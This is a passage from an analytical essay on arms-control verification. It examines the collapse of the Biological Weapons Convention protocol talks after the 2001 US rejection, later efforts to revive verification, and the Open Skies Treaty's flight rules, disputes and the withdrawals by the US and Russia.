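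Many non-aligned states also opposed compulsory clarification visits, especially to undeclared sites. Brugger reports in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* that these states expected more of the visits than Western countries. They were probably right, since the countries with the best intelligence services were mostly Western and would have raised most of the questions. A poor country with frequent epidemics also had a reason to worry about outbreak investigations. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in public health, where countries report outbreaks only if they trust that nobody will punish them for it.

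These concerns justified safeguards against false accusations, and the text included some. Accusers had to submit evidence beyond press reports, and the council could suspend the rights of a member that abused the procedure. The states that wanted more hurdles included China and Iran, which Washington suspected of having weapons programmes. Ward is blunt about Russia but finds China's and Iran's motives obscure.

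Pakistan went furthest, saying it would support the protocol only if a state could refuse an investigation on national-security grounds. That would have made every investigation voluntary, because a government with a secret weapons laboratory can always say that its security is at stake. But Congress had written the same exception into American law for chemical inspections in 1998.

### Aid, visits and export controls

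Other non-aligned demands were mainly about aid rather than what inspectors might see. Developing countries regarded Article X as a promise that richer members had not kept, and wanted the protocol to require financial and technical help. Rosenberg writes that all parties accepted some cooperation as a necessary incentive to join. In 1999, however, the non-aligned states proposed that visits to provide technical help take priority over random visits. Under that proposal, if enough countries asked for help in a given year, there would have been no random visits that year. Tóth reserved at least half of all visits for transparency and limited assistance visits to a quarter.

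Export controls caused a more serious dispute. The Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western governments, coordinates its members' restrictions on equipment and materials that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an attempt to replace such controls with a common system. If an importer promised to use the goods peacefully, the exporter would have to license the sale. If the exporter refused, a panel of experts would make a binding decision by majority vote.

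The exporter would have had to show the panel that the buyer was doing banned work. That might have meant revealing secret intelligence and how the exporter obtained it, a risk that also discourages governments from requesting challenge inspections. If the exporter kept its sources secret, it would have had to sell equipment to a country it suspected. Western governments had good reason to reject this, even if some export refusals were unfair. The composite text required members only to review and report on their own controls. Iran said there would be no protocol until the issue was settled.

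### American divisions

American officials could not agree on what they wanted from the protocol. According to Ward, one group wanted to copy the chemical weapons treaty, with broad declarations and random inspections. The other thought biology was too different for that approach and wanted limited declarations with strong investigations. The two groups argued from 1995 to 2000, and American policy moved slowly from the second position towards a mixture of the two.

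According to Pearson and colleagues, the United States submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers, while South Africa submitted 78 and Britain 44. Several American papers dealt with narrowing what inspectors could reach. Rosenberg and Pearson's group both say that American pressure reduced the number of defence laboratories and production plants that members had to declare. Rosenberg adds that this pressure removed sampling from visits and gave hosts control of access in place of stricter managed access rules. Visits were originally meant to confirm that declarations were accurate, but at American insistence they would only increase confidence that declarations were consistent.

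In February 2001 the United States proposed that field investigators see buildings only from the outside, and that a host be allowed to refuse to give up a sample. At the same time, it supported outbreak investigations, which depend heavily on samples.

Rosenberg and Pearson's group were campaigning for the protocol, so they had reason to stress American obstruction, just as Ward had reason to stress obstruction by others. But Ward confirms that Washington was divided and that it accepted random visits only to improve transparency, not to check declarations. Zanders and colleagues, who took no part in the dispute, also say that the United States several times submitted papers that weakened proposed measures. The United States was reasonably concerned to protect legitimate defence work, but its demands and those of non-aligned states together produced a text that gave hosts control over most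 of what visitors would see and required a majority vote before anyone could investigate a suspect laboratory.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward argues that the protocol was doomed from 1994, because the mandate gave equal standing to states that wanted to weaken the convention. He thinks Western governments would eventually have had to accept a harmful protocol or walk away. His post in the delegation ended a month before the composite text appeared, and by his account, his own government escapes most of the blame.

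During the spring session of 2001, seven countries (China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka) issued a joint statement on 4 May, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). Ward quotes them as citing "wide differences" and calling for a return to the rolling text. Russia called parts of Tóth's draft unacceptable. Under the consensus rule, any one of these governments could have blocked agreement. Yet none had rejected the text outright, and *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the session ended with applause and some sense of accomplishment.

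By July the text had much more support. Pearson and colleagues report that statements on 23 and 24 July, on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states, backed it as the basis for adopting a protocol that year. If their count is right, only about four states, including the United States, had not yet endorsed it, so several of the seven signatories, or Russia, must have changed position since May. Zanders and colleagues confirm that some non-aligned states with earlier reservations had changed position. The September editorial said more cautiously that a majority appeared to find the text adequate.

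Iran could have endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiation in July and still refused to agree to it in August without changes to export controls. Rosenberg also argues that critics such as China and Iran had been using American silence as cover. They could sound flexible or stay vague while they expected Washington to block the text.

Ward is right that agreement was far from certain, and further bargaining would probably have weakened the inspections again. But he does not show that failure was inevitable. As he notes, chairmen's texts had broken similar deadlocks in the talks on chemical weapons and nuclear testing. In both cases, critics won late concessions and a treaty followed. Nobody found out how far the holdouts of 2001 would have compromised, because on 25 July the United States announced that it could not support the text, even with changes.

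## The American rejection of the biological protocol, and its aftermath, 2001 to 2026

Ambassador Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation in Geneva, announced the rejection in a speech on 25 July 2001. He had also chaired the policy review that led to it, which found 37 problems with the draft, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues that the protocol would do little to deter cheating and would put military and commercial secrets at risk, and that no redrafting could fix it. Within weeks, Pearson and colleagues answered the statement almost sentence by sentence.

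### Too many laboratories to list

Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of sites relevant to the convention. They opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate. He thought chemical plants were easier to monitor. The ingredients of nerve gas are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and economics limits how many there are. Inspectors can visit all of them repeatedly, and a plant missing from the list is itself suspicious. In biology, almost any sizeable laboratory could do banned work. The protocol would therefore have listed an almost random selection of relevant sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness".

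Pearson and colleagues replied that the negotiators had always meant to list only the most relevant sites. In national surveys, Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Mahley had also overstated how thorough the chemical treaty was. Its members do not declare plants that could make a listed chemical but don't, or plants that make less than a set amount. The treaty's broadest category covers some 5,500 plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. For 2000, the year inspections of that category began, the inspectorate planned six visits, or about 0.1 per cent of the plants.

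That figure weakens Mahley's argument. If the United States really had 10,000 relevant biological sites, the protocol's limit of seven random visits a year to any one country would have covered 0.07 per cent of them, not much below the rate Washington had accepted for ordinary chemical plants. Still, a careful cheater would avoid any site on a short list of the most relevant ones. The protocol's supporters accepted that visiting listed sites makes cheating harder but doesn't find the cheater.

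### Visits to innocent countries, and visits that prove nothing

Most of the world's biotechnology was in rich democracies, so most visits would go to the countries least likely to be making biological weapons. Mahley saw this as wasted effort. Pearson and colleagues answered that no treaty could single out suspects and still win general support, and that under the chemical treaty, too, fewer than 40 per cent of members received routine inspections. They added that a state planning to cheat would probably not join the protocol at all. That point supports Mahley's argument more than theirs, because visits cannot catch a state that has not joined.

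Equal treatment is the better reason for the United States to have accepted visits. West Germany and Japan had accepted nuclear inspectors partly because the United States and Britain offered to admit them too, although nobody expected to find a secret bomb programme in either of those two countries. Similarly, the United States would have had to open its own laboratories to visitors in order to send them to Russian and Iranian ones.

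Mahley's boldest claim was that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information". Pearson's group conceded that the information would be incomplete, as it is under every arms agreement, but disputed that it would be useless. Rosenberg gives the example of Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors became good at noticing when a site did not fit its stated purpose. Proving a violation was harder, but they at least knew what to ask. This is a fair reply to Mahley's claim about very intrusive inspections, but a weaker defence of the protocol's random visits, in which four people would have seen what the host chose to show them.

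Mahley also judged the protocol by whether it was verifiable, which to American officials means that they can detect a violation with high confidence before it becomes a military threat. But in September 2000 he had told Congress that Washington never expected the protocol to meet this standard, and had instead sought "greater transparency" that could make cheating harder (Rosenberg quotes the testimony). In 1994 the United States had itself proposed a mandate that included short-notice, on-site measures at commercial, academic and government facilities.

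Opponents of a nuclear test ban had asked for the same kind of certainty forty years earlier. Pearson's group instead compared the protocol with the convention alone, which provides for no visits. By that comparison, even a weak visit is a gain if it places little burden on the host.

### What visitors might learn

Mahley thought inspection would seriously harm the host country. Two weeks before his speech, he told a congressional subcommittee that publishing extensive details of American biological defences could give an attacker "a roadmap to exploit our vulnerabilities" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). In Geneva he added that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and so had the most to lose.

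Mahley was worried that defensive research would be exposed, not that it would be banned. Pearson and colleagues pointed to an article in the draft that protected every member's right to do such research, but this did not address his concern. Their stronger argument was that the declarations did not require secret information or any account of weaknesses. Other governments with biodefence programmes had not raised this concern, and the United States already published more about its programme than any other country. Mahley also complained that the exemptions for some defence laboratories would let a cheater hide work in them, though American negotiators had asked for those exemptions.

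He was more specific about trade secrets. A plant's total capacity shows the size of its market and its likely profit, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment may be what makes the plant efficient. A company cannot protect this information by covering one machine, because an expert might still infer it from whatever stayed in view. A competitor could then skip years of costly research. West German fuel manufacturers had made much the same complaint in 1968.

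Pearson's group answered that American industry would receive perhaps four visits a year, each of no more than two days, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out about 22,000 inspections. The comparison is a good answer to complaints about inconvenience but a weak one to worries about leaks, because FDA inspectors work for the American government and foreign visitors would not. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, exploited that difference when he said on television that the protocol would allow "Libyan and Iraqi inspectors to start poking around American pharmaceutical companies". In fact, the protocol gave no government the right to send its own inspectors. The visitors would have worked for the new international organisation, though some might have come from unfriendly countries.

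Mahley's subtlest argument was that the protections for company secrets would hurt the companies that used them. A company that covered a lot of its equipment would look as if it had something to hide, and a rival firm or a hostile government could exploit this with a false accusation. The company could clear its name only by revealing the secret, and by then it might already have lost business. Pearson and colleagues replied that critics of the chemical treaty had predicted the same thing and it had not happened. Four years of chemical inspections is a short record, but Britain's practice inspections support their view, because openness about most things earned the inspectors' trust.

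Together, the two commercial arguments would make any arrangement unacceptable, because limits on what visitors see would either protect too little or make the host look guilty. Mahley did not say how much protection would be enough, as someone looking for a workable balance would have. He said that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

He also objected to other delegations' demands, such as the demand to abolish separate export controls. The chairman had left these demands out of the draft, so they were a poor reason for rejecting it.

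### What the drug companies wanted

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's main American trade association, supported the ban on biological weapons but opposed routine visits. It wanted any investigation to require the votes of three-quarters of the governments deciding on it, and managed access once the team arrived. In August 2000 industry representatives and the Federation of American Scientists published a joint article on safeguards that Congress could write into law if the United States joined the protocol.

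The companies were especially worried about their microbial strains, according to Rosenberg. A strain is easier to steal than a factory layout because a thief needs only a few cells and can grow more. The final draft made large concessions to the companies. Besides the exemptions for drug plants and the limits on sampling and access, it required no confidential information in declarations. It also required a majority vote to investigate a plant, which was less protection than the industry had asked for but still a real barrier to investigations.

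In the summer of 2001, the industry's organisations avoided taking a position on this draft. Rosenberg thinks that American officials had encouraged the industry's earlier criticism and used it to hide their own concerns. She points out that European drug companies, many of them part of the same multinationals, had helped their governments develop policies in favour of the protocol. Although she was campaigning for the protocol, this observation is hard to explain away, because a multinational with a secret process has the same reason to protect it in Europe as in the United States.

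The industry still had some influence on the outcome. Its demands for managed access helped weaken the visits, which gave officials better grounds for their existing doubts that visits would catch anyone.

### Russian visitors at Pfizer

American companies did have one bad experience to cite. British and American experts visited four Soviet biological institutes in January 1991, after their governments had pressed Moscow about a suspected weapons programme. The hosts kept them out of important areas. Later that year, Soviet experts visited former American weapons programme sites in the United States. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia made the visits reciprocal in a joint statement, usually called the trilateral agreement.

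Its terms were far more intrusive than anything in the later protocol. Each side could visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Access was supposed to be unrestricted, except where needed to protect commercial secrets under principles that the three governments would agree on.

In February 1994 a Russian team used these rights to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The Russians had reason to choose it, because the US government had built it during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs, and Pfizer had bought it afterwards. The State Department coordinated the visit and handled it badly, which made the drug industry much warier of international inspections. That wariness was understandable, but it came largely from how the American government had treated Pfizer, and it is not evidence that the Russians left with a trade secret.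 The rules of the 2001 draft would also have prevented much of what the trilateral agreement permitted.

The same arrangement better supports Mahley on whether visits work. In November 1992 American and British observers joined a Russian inquiry into an institute in St Petersburg. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on, but the observers thought it superficial. When they visited four more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, their hosts again kept them out of the suspicious areas, and by 1996 the three governments had abandoned the process. A determined host had defeated visits that were unrestricted on paper. The visitors did learn that Russia was unwilling to let them look, which was worth knowing, but they could not find out why.

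### The trial visits

While the protocol talks went on, a number of governments tried out visits at home and reported the results to the other delegations. Pearson and colleagues list eleven of these reports:

| Reported | Government | Site |
|---|---|---|
| July 1996 | Britain and Brazil | Vaccine and serum plant |
| July 1996 | Australia | Biological production plant |
| December 1997 | Britain | Industrial plant |
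| January 1998 | Britain | Pharmaceutical research laboratory |
| August 1998 | Five Nordic countries | Biopharmaceutical plant |
| September 1998 | Austria | Pharmaceutical plant |
| January 1999 | Iran | Vaccine and serum plant |
| June 1999 | Switzerland | Industrial plant |
| August 1999 | Germany | Industrial plant |
| March 2000 | Spain | Biodefence laboratory |
| December 2000 | Australia | Biodefence laboratory |

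Of the twelve trials that Rosenberg counts, all with reassuring results on confidentiality, half involved more than one country or had foreign observers.

This is better evidence than Mahley offered, but most of the governments concerned wanted the protocol to succeed, and a friendly visitor does not test a company's defences as an industrial spy would. Iran's report is useful here because Iran was not enthusiastic about visits and had less motive than Britain or Australia to say that they were safe. The Spanish and Australian trials are also useful because they took place in defence laboratories, where Mahley thought the risk was greatest. None of the trials could show whether a visit would expose a weapons programme, because the hosts had no such programme, or at least admitted to none.

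The United States submitted no trial of its own, but it did have experience of chemical inspections. In September 2000, Mahley told Congress that these inspections of military and commercial sites had gone ahead "without sacrificing sensitive national security or commercial proprietary information", and that he was confident of achieving equal protection in biology by the time any protocol was in place. Ten months later he called the safeguards insufficient, but cited no leak from the inspections in between.

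The government's commercial objection looks largely like a pretext. The companies had real secrets to protect, and some were sincerely worried. But the draft had already met most of their requests, the trials had gone well, and the official who raised the objection had recently told Congress that the problem could be solved.

### The secret projects

The security objection became easier to judge on 4 September 2001, when Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* on three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested how well it worked. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada to find out whether such a plant could be detected. The factory made harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. Jefferson was a plan to reproduce a genetically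 altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had created, and to test the American vaccine against it.

All three projects had a defensive purpose. A government that wants to detect a hidden germ factory has a good reason to build one and see what it looks like from outside. But the convention bans any weapon or equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and American officials disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal. If inspectors had found the same projects in Iran, Washington would almost certainly have treated them as evidence of a weapons programme.

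Administration officials told the reporters that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. So Mahley's concern about biodefence was real, although he could hardly explain it in public.

Random visits probably would not have uncovered any of this. They would have been limited to declared sites, and the exemptions the United States had won might well have covered a plant as small as the one in Nevada. At a declared laboratory, the host could have kept visitors out of the room that held the bomblet. An investigation might have got closer, but only if another government had known where to look and won the vote to approve it.

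The declarations were a bigger problem for Washington than the visits. Members had to declare ten years of defensive work, which covered all three projects. If the United States had described them vaguely, other governments might have asked awkward questions, and if it had left them out, it would have been breaking the protocol from the first day. A truthful description could have left out the vaccine's weaknesses and the bomblet's design, but it would have started an argument about whether the work was legal.

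The objection was a sound reason to keep the results of vaccine and weapons tests secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the existence of the projects. An outside government cannot tell a defensive bomblet from an offensive one if it does not know the bomblet exists, and secret work of this kind makes other countries suspect an offensive program.

### Twenty years without negotiations

The talks collapsed after the American announcement. An official close to the negotiations told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol at that session. Most of the others, however, were unwilling to continue without the United States. They spent the remaining weeks on a procedural report, but could not agree even on that because they were divided over whether it should blame the United States. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that the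 Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, wrote that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

In December 2001, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, the members settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects, such as laboratory security and disease surveillance, with no power to negotiate a treaty.

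Mahley had promised new ideas, and at his press conference in July he had mentioned stronger export controls, codes of ethics for scientists and a better response to outbreaks of disease. These might all be useful, but none would let anyone check a suspect laboratory. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote him as saying in 2010 that American agencies did the work needed to criticise other countries' proposals, but not the work needed to come up with better ones. Senior officials had never made the protocol a priority. His admission considerably weakens the 2001 speech's claim that no acceptable balance exists, since the agencies had not seriously looked for one.

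The stalemate lasted two decades. Some governments that had delayed the negotiations in the 1990s became keen advocates of verification. They risked little by this as long as the United States was sure to refuse.

### Verification returns to the agenda

The American position softened in November 2022, when Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, told a review conference that members should explore what might work today, including "possible verification measures". The conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's subjects included compliance and verification, and it could discuss legally binding measures.

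On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or whether anyone would visit a laboratory.

Such a system could help with one of Mahley's problems, the difficulty of keeping track of tens of thousands of laboratories. Software could combine declarations, equipment purchases, scientific papers and disease reports, and flag the few laboratories that looked odd. It could not show what was happening inside a closed room, and working out what a fermenter was for would be as hard with software as it is for a human inspector, so people would still have to visit the flagged sites. The system would also need a great deal of information about every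 member's biodefence work in one place, creating a more detailed roadmap than the one Mahley feared in 2001.

Little seems to have come of the proposal so far, and the US government does not appear to have published a design. A year after the speech, on the day Trump met President Xi in Washington, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons. The Initiative (NTI) is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

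The working group has also moved slowly. At its ninth session, in August 2026, it made some progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. Delegations still disagreed sharply about controls on the transfer of materials and equipment, as they had in the 1990s. They had five negotiating days left before the next review conference in 2027 to finish a report on seven subjects, including compliance and verification.

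The group met again in Geneva on 7 December to work on strengthening the convention, which still had no inspectors. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned the group in a video address that AI could greatly increase the threat of biological weapons, which could cause a catastrophe "from which the world never recovers".

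## Open Skies: flights restricted, then abandoned, 1992 to 2021

Unlike the biological protocol, the Treaty on Open Skies took effect. It let members photograph one another's territory from the air, and they made more than 1,500 flights in almost two decades. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

In May 1989, President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bush thought the United States was already so open that the Soviets would learn little by flying over it, while Americans had much to learn about the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had refused the flights because of this imbalance. But by 1989 both countries had long photographed each other from satellites, so they had less left to hide, and the Soviets agreed to negotiate. The first members signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

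Russia did not ratify the Open Skies Treaty until 2001. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, writes that many Russians still saw the flights as legalised spying. Members made about 400 trial flights in the meantime, which helped persuade Moscow, whose fleet of surveillance satellites was shrinking. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2002 and eventually had 34 members in Europe, North America and northern Asia.

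### How a flight worked

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) required each member to accept a fixed number of flights over its territory each year and barred it from making more than it accepted. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for countries such as Germany and Britain, and 2 for Portugal. Any two members had equal rights to fly over each other, though they did not have to use them.

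Suppose Canada wanted to photograph a Russian army base. It had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived, but could keep the route to itself until then. After arriving, the team submitted an exact flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes because of weather, airfield conditions or a breach of the treaty's rules. The changes could not put any part of the country out of view. If the two sides still disagreed after eight hours, Canada could cancel the flight without having it count against its quota. The plane could not circle over one spot, and the team had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.

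The 72-hour notice period gave the host some of the protection that managed access gives during ground inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), it was long enough for the host to suspend a sensitive exercise.

The treaty also limited how much detail the sensors could record. Cameras could not separate objects less than 30 centimetres apart, which was good enough to count vehicles and aircraft but too coarse to show the details of electronic equipment. The limits were 50 centimetres for heat sensors and three metres for radar. At half the height, a camera can separate objects about half as far apart, so each type of aircraft had a minimum height for each sensor. Members certified the aircraft and sensors before their first use, and every member could send experts to take part.

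The host country could inspect the visitors' plane before it took off, or insist on supplying its own. If the visitors used their plane, the host put two monitors and an interpreter aboard, plus another monitor for each sensor control station. The crew could not transmit images during the flight, and afterwards they sealed the film in front of both sides. The host received a copy, and any other member could buy one.

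Unlike most hosts of inspections, a state overflown under this treaty knew what the inspectors had learned, because it had approved the camera, watched the crew use it and received the same pictures. The treaty also limited the pictures' resolution, so a flight gave the United States little that its satellites had not already photographed. These safeguards let each side tolerate flights over places it would normally protect. In August 2017, for example, a Russian plane took photographs near the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon, in airspace that had been mostly closed since the attacks of September 2001 (Bell and Wier, 2019, *Open Skies Treaty*).

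By Sokov's figures, American planes made 181 flights over Russia and Belarus under the treaty, more than twice the 77 that Russian planes made over the United States. Other members made more than 500 flights over Russia, according to NTI.

### Where the planes could not go

The longest dispute grew out of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, after which Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty bars observation flights within ten kilometres of the border of a non-member state. In May 2010, according to the online journal Riddle, Russia began refusing flights within ten kilometres of the two regions because it regarded them as non-member states. Other members regarded them as part of Georgia, a treaty member, so they thought the rule did not apply.

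Neither side could give way without conceding the dispute over who owned the regions. Closing the strip probably hid little, because the treaty allows cameras that cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on either side of the plane. A plane flying just outside the strip could photograph much of it at an angle.

In April 2012 Georgia closed its own airspace to Russian observation flights, which was also hard to reconcile with the treaty. Members had to agree by consensus on how to distribute each year's flights, and the dispute kept them from agreeing for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year. Davis (2021), in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, notes that Russia offered in 2018 to open the strip if Georgia would admit Russian planes. Flights elsewhere resumed in 2019, but the two countries had still not settled the dispute by the end of 2020.

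In June 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. That spring a Polish plane had flown about 1,500 kilometres back and forth over the region, which Russia said had disrupted civilian air traffic. Kaliningrad is only about 200 kilometres from west to east, so the limit reduced the number of possible crossings from about seven to two or three.

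Russia argued that its 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad was fair, because the United States restricted flights over Alaska and the limit still allowed much denser coverage of Kaliningrad than Russian planes could get of Alaska. Its safety argument was weaker, because members had agreed that observation flights would take priority over regular air traffic, and Russia could have negotiated the timing of a crowded route without limiting every later flight. The disruption to air traffic may have been real, but the limit also made it harder to examine a region where the United States suspected Russia of placing nuclear-armed missiles.

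In 2017 the United States limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet, and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. According to Kertysova (2021), in *Closing the Open Skies*, it also restricted flights over Alaska's Aleutian Islands in response to Russia's restrictions over Kaliningrad, though Russia had cited an American limit over Alaska as a precedent for its own. Russia then reduced the number of airbases open to American planes from January 2018 (The Moscow Times, 2017). The American restrictions look like retaliation, since Washington did not cite any particular secret they were meant to protect. They did not get Russia to lift its restrictions over Kaliningrad, and they gave Moscow another grievance.

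In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American and Canadian flight over Tsentr-2019, a large military exercise. It said the airspace was too busy to be safe and offered another time, which the United States rejected. Military exercises do crowd the airspace, but they can also disguise preparations for an attack, and photographs taken afterward cannot give a warning in time. The refusal affected only one flight, but it undermined the treaty's purpose more directly than the other restrictions did.

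Russia became more flexible in early 2020. In February it let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, slightly more than its own limit allowed. It also indicated that it would be less reluctant to allow flights over major exercises, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020).

### Better cameras on Russian planes

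American officers also objected to what Russia learned from the flights it was allowed to make. In 2016 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports. Russia was replacing its film cameras with digital ones, whose images are quicker to process and easier to combine with other data. Some American officials thought better optics would help Russia make up for its weaker satellites.

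The treaty limited image resolution to 30 centimetres for digital cameras as well as film, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellite images were available at 25 centimetres. Digital cameras could therefore have given Russia a real advantage, but one that the treaty had anticipated. The United States approved Russia's new Tu-214ON aircraft in early 2019, which also suggests that its equipment met the agreed standard. That April the plane flew over training centres for American missile defences and the White Sands test range, according to the Russian International Affairs Council.

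The United States was also free to buy digital cameras, but its two ageing observation planes still used film. The planes broke down so often that the country completed only 64 per cent of its planned flights over Russia in 2017. James Mattis, the defence secretary, complained about this in a letter in May 2018 but said the treaty was still in the United States' interest.

Congress was reluctant to pay for replacements. Mac Thornberry, a senior House Republican, wanted to withhold the money until Russia met a list of conditions (Arms Control Wonk, 2018). They included demands unrelated to the cameras, such as leaving Crimea and extraditing Russians involved in unlawful activities around the 2016 American election.

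### Why the United States left

On 21 May 2020 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Georgian strip, Kaliningrad, the exercise and a refuelling airfield that Russia had designated in occupied Crimea. He also said that Russia appeared to be using the photographs to choose targets in the United States and Europe for precision-guided missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November, after the six months' notice the treaty requires.

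A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. If it had notified Congress on the day of Pompeo's announcement, the United States could not have left until March 2021, two months into the next presidential term. The administration considered the law an improper limit on the president's powers and ignored it.

Russia's violations were Pompeo's main public reason for leaving the treaty, and some of them were serious. But Russia had already kept the strip closed for ten years and limited flights over Kaliningrad for six. From 2005 to 2017, the State Department expressed concerns about Russian compliance in its public reports without formally finding a violation. It first did so in the 2018 report, the first drafted fully under President Trump. Germany, France, Poland and Britain repeatedly told Pompeo that the problems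 did not justify leaving. They were much closer to the Russian army than the United States was, and could have been expected to care more about what Russia was hiding.

Pompeo said Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. But when a reporter asked what Russia would have to do, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said only that "we'll have to deal with [that] when we encounter it", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. Pompeo also said the United States would probably have left long before if its allies had not valued the treaty, according to Defense One's *Pompeo Announces Open Skies Withdrawal* (2020). These remarks suggest that full Russian compliance would not have been enough to keep the United States in.

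The espionage argument had some merit. Russia had weaker satellites than America, so it probably gained more from each flight. But Ford declined to explain the evidence about targeting and conceded that using the images this way was "not a violation per se". This was surprising, because Article IX lets members use the images only for the treaty's purposes. Members had also always expected the flights to photograph roads, ports and factories. Leaving the treaty would not stop Russia from buying commercial images or flying over American bases in Europe. Sokov points out that the Soviet Union had made much the same argument about espionage in 1955.

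A senior official gave a different reason, telling a reporter that "we get nothing out of it", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Officials Threaten Open Skies Treaty*. American satellites made most of the flights redundant for Washington, though satellites follow fixed orbits and clouds can block their view. But most analysts had expected this overlap when the United States signed in 1992, and supporters had valued the treaty mainly for what it gave allies. Satellites made it possible for the United States to do without the treaty, but they don't explain why it left in 2020.

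Domestic politics explains the timing better. The Trump administration had already left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and the INF missile treaty in 2019. Mattis, who had defended Open Skies, had left the administration by early 2019, and many in Congress were hostile to the treaty. Sokov traces the decline back to the Obama administration, which let military critics attack the treaty in public and made little effort to defend it. He criticizes Washington much more than Moscow, but he admits that Russia made its concessions on Kaliningrad months after reports that Trump had decided to leave.

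Joe Biden condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, but on 27 May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. Officials cited a "complete absence of progress" on Russian compliance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Biden administration tells Russia that the U.S. won't rejoin the Open* (2021). Rejoining would probably also have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Biden was unlikely to get. The Air Force was already sending its two observation planes to storage in Arizona.

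### Images that allies could pass on

Russia had good reasons to stay in the treaty. Only 14 per cent of its observation flights had been over the United States, and it could still photograph American forces in Europe. But the exchange was no longer equal, because Russian planes could not fly over the United States, while America's allies could fly over Russia and give Washington the pictures.

In November 2020 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, demanded that the remaining members guarantee in writing that they would allow flights over all their territory, including any American bases, and would not pass images of Russia to the United States. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia submitted a draft decision on 11 December to the treaty's commission in Vienna, which was due to discuss it on 25 January. On 22 December, however, Russia demanded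 that members accept the draft in legally binding form before 1 January. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but said they were willing to keep talking. On 15 January Russia announced that it was starting to withdraw.

The treaty already restricted the images to members, so Russia was partly asking its neighbours to repeat a promise they had made. Sokov notes that even after a new promise, an ally could have withheld the photographs from Washington but shared what it had learned from them through NATO's ordinary exchange of intelligence. Russia would have had no way to check. The treaty's safeguards let a host control how visitors collected information, but the host had to trust other governments with any copies they held.

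Russia's concern was therefore sound in principle, though the practical harm was probably small because the United States had good satellites. Russia also gave the other members little chance to address this concern. The ultimatum allowed them ten days over the new year, and strict quarantine rules had already made flights over Russia almost impossible. But Russia kept offering to reconsider if the United States returned, and it did not give formal notice until 18 June 2021, three weeks after Biden refused to rejoin. This suggests that Russia was worried about the imbalance but was also using the data issue to pressure Europe and Washington. Its withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021.

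### What the other members lost

Graef estimates that almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus. NATO members did not fly over one another, so for many of them Russia was the main reason to take part. Canada had flown more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus.

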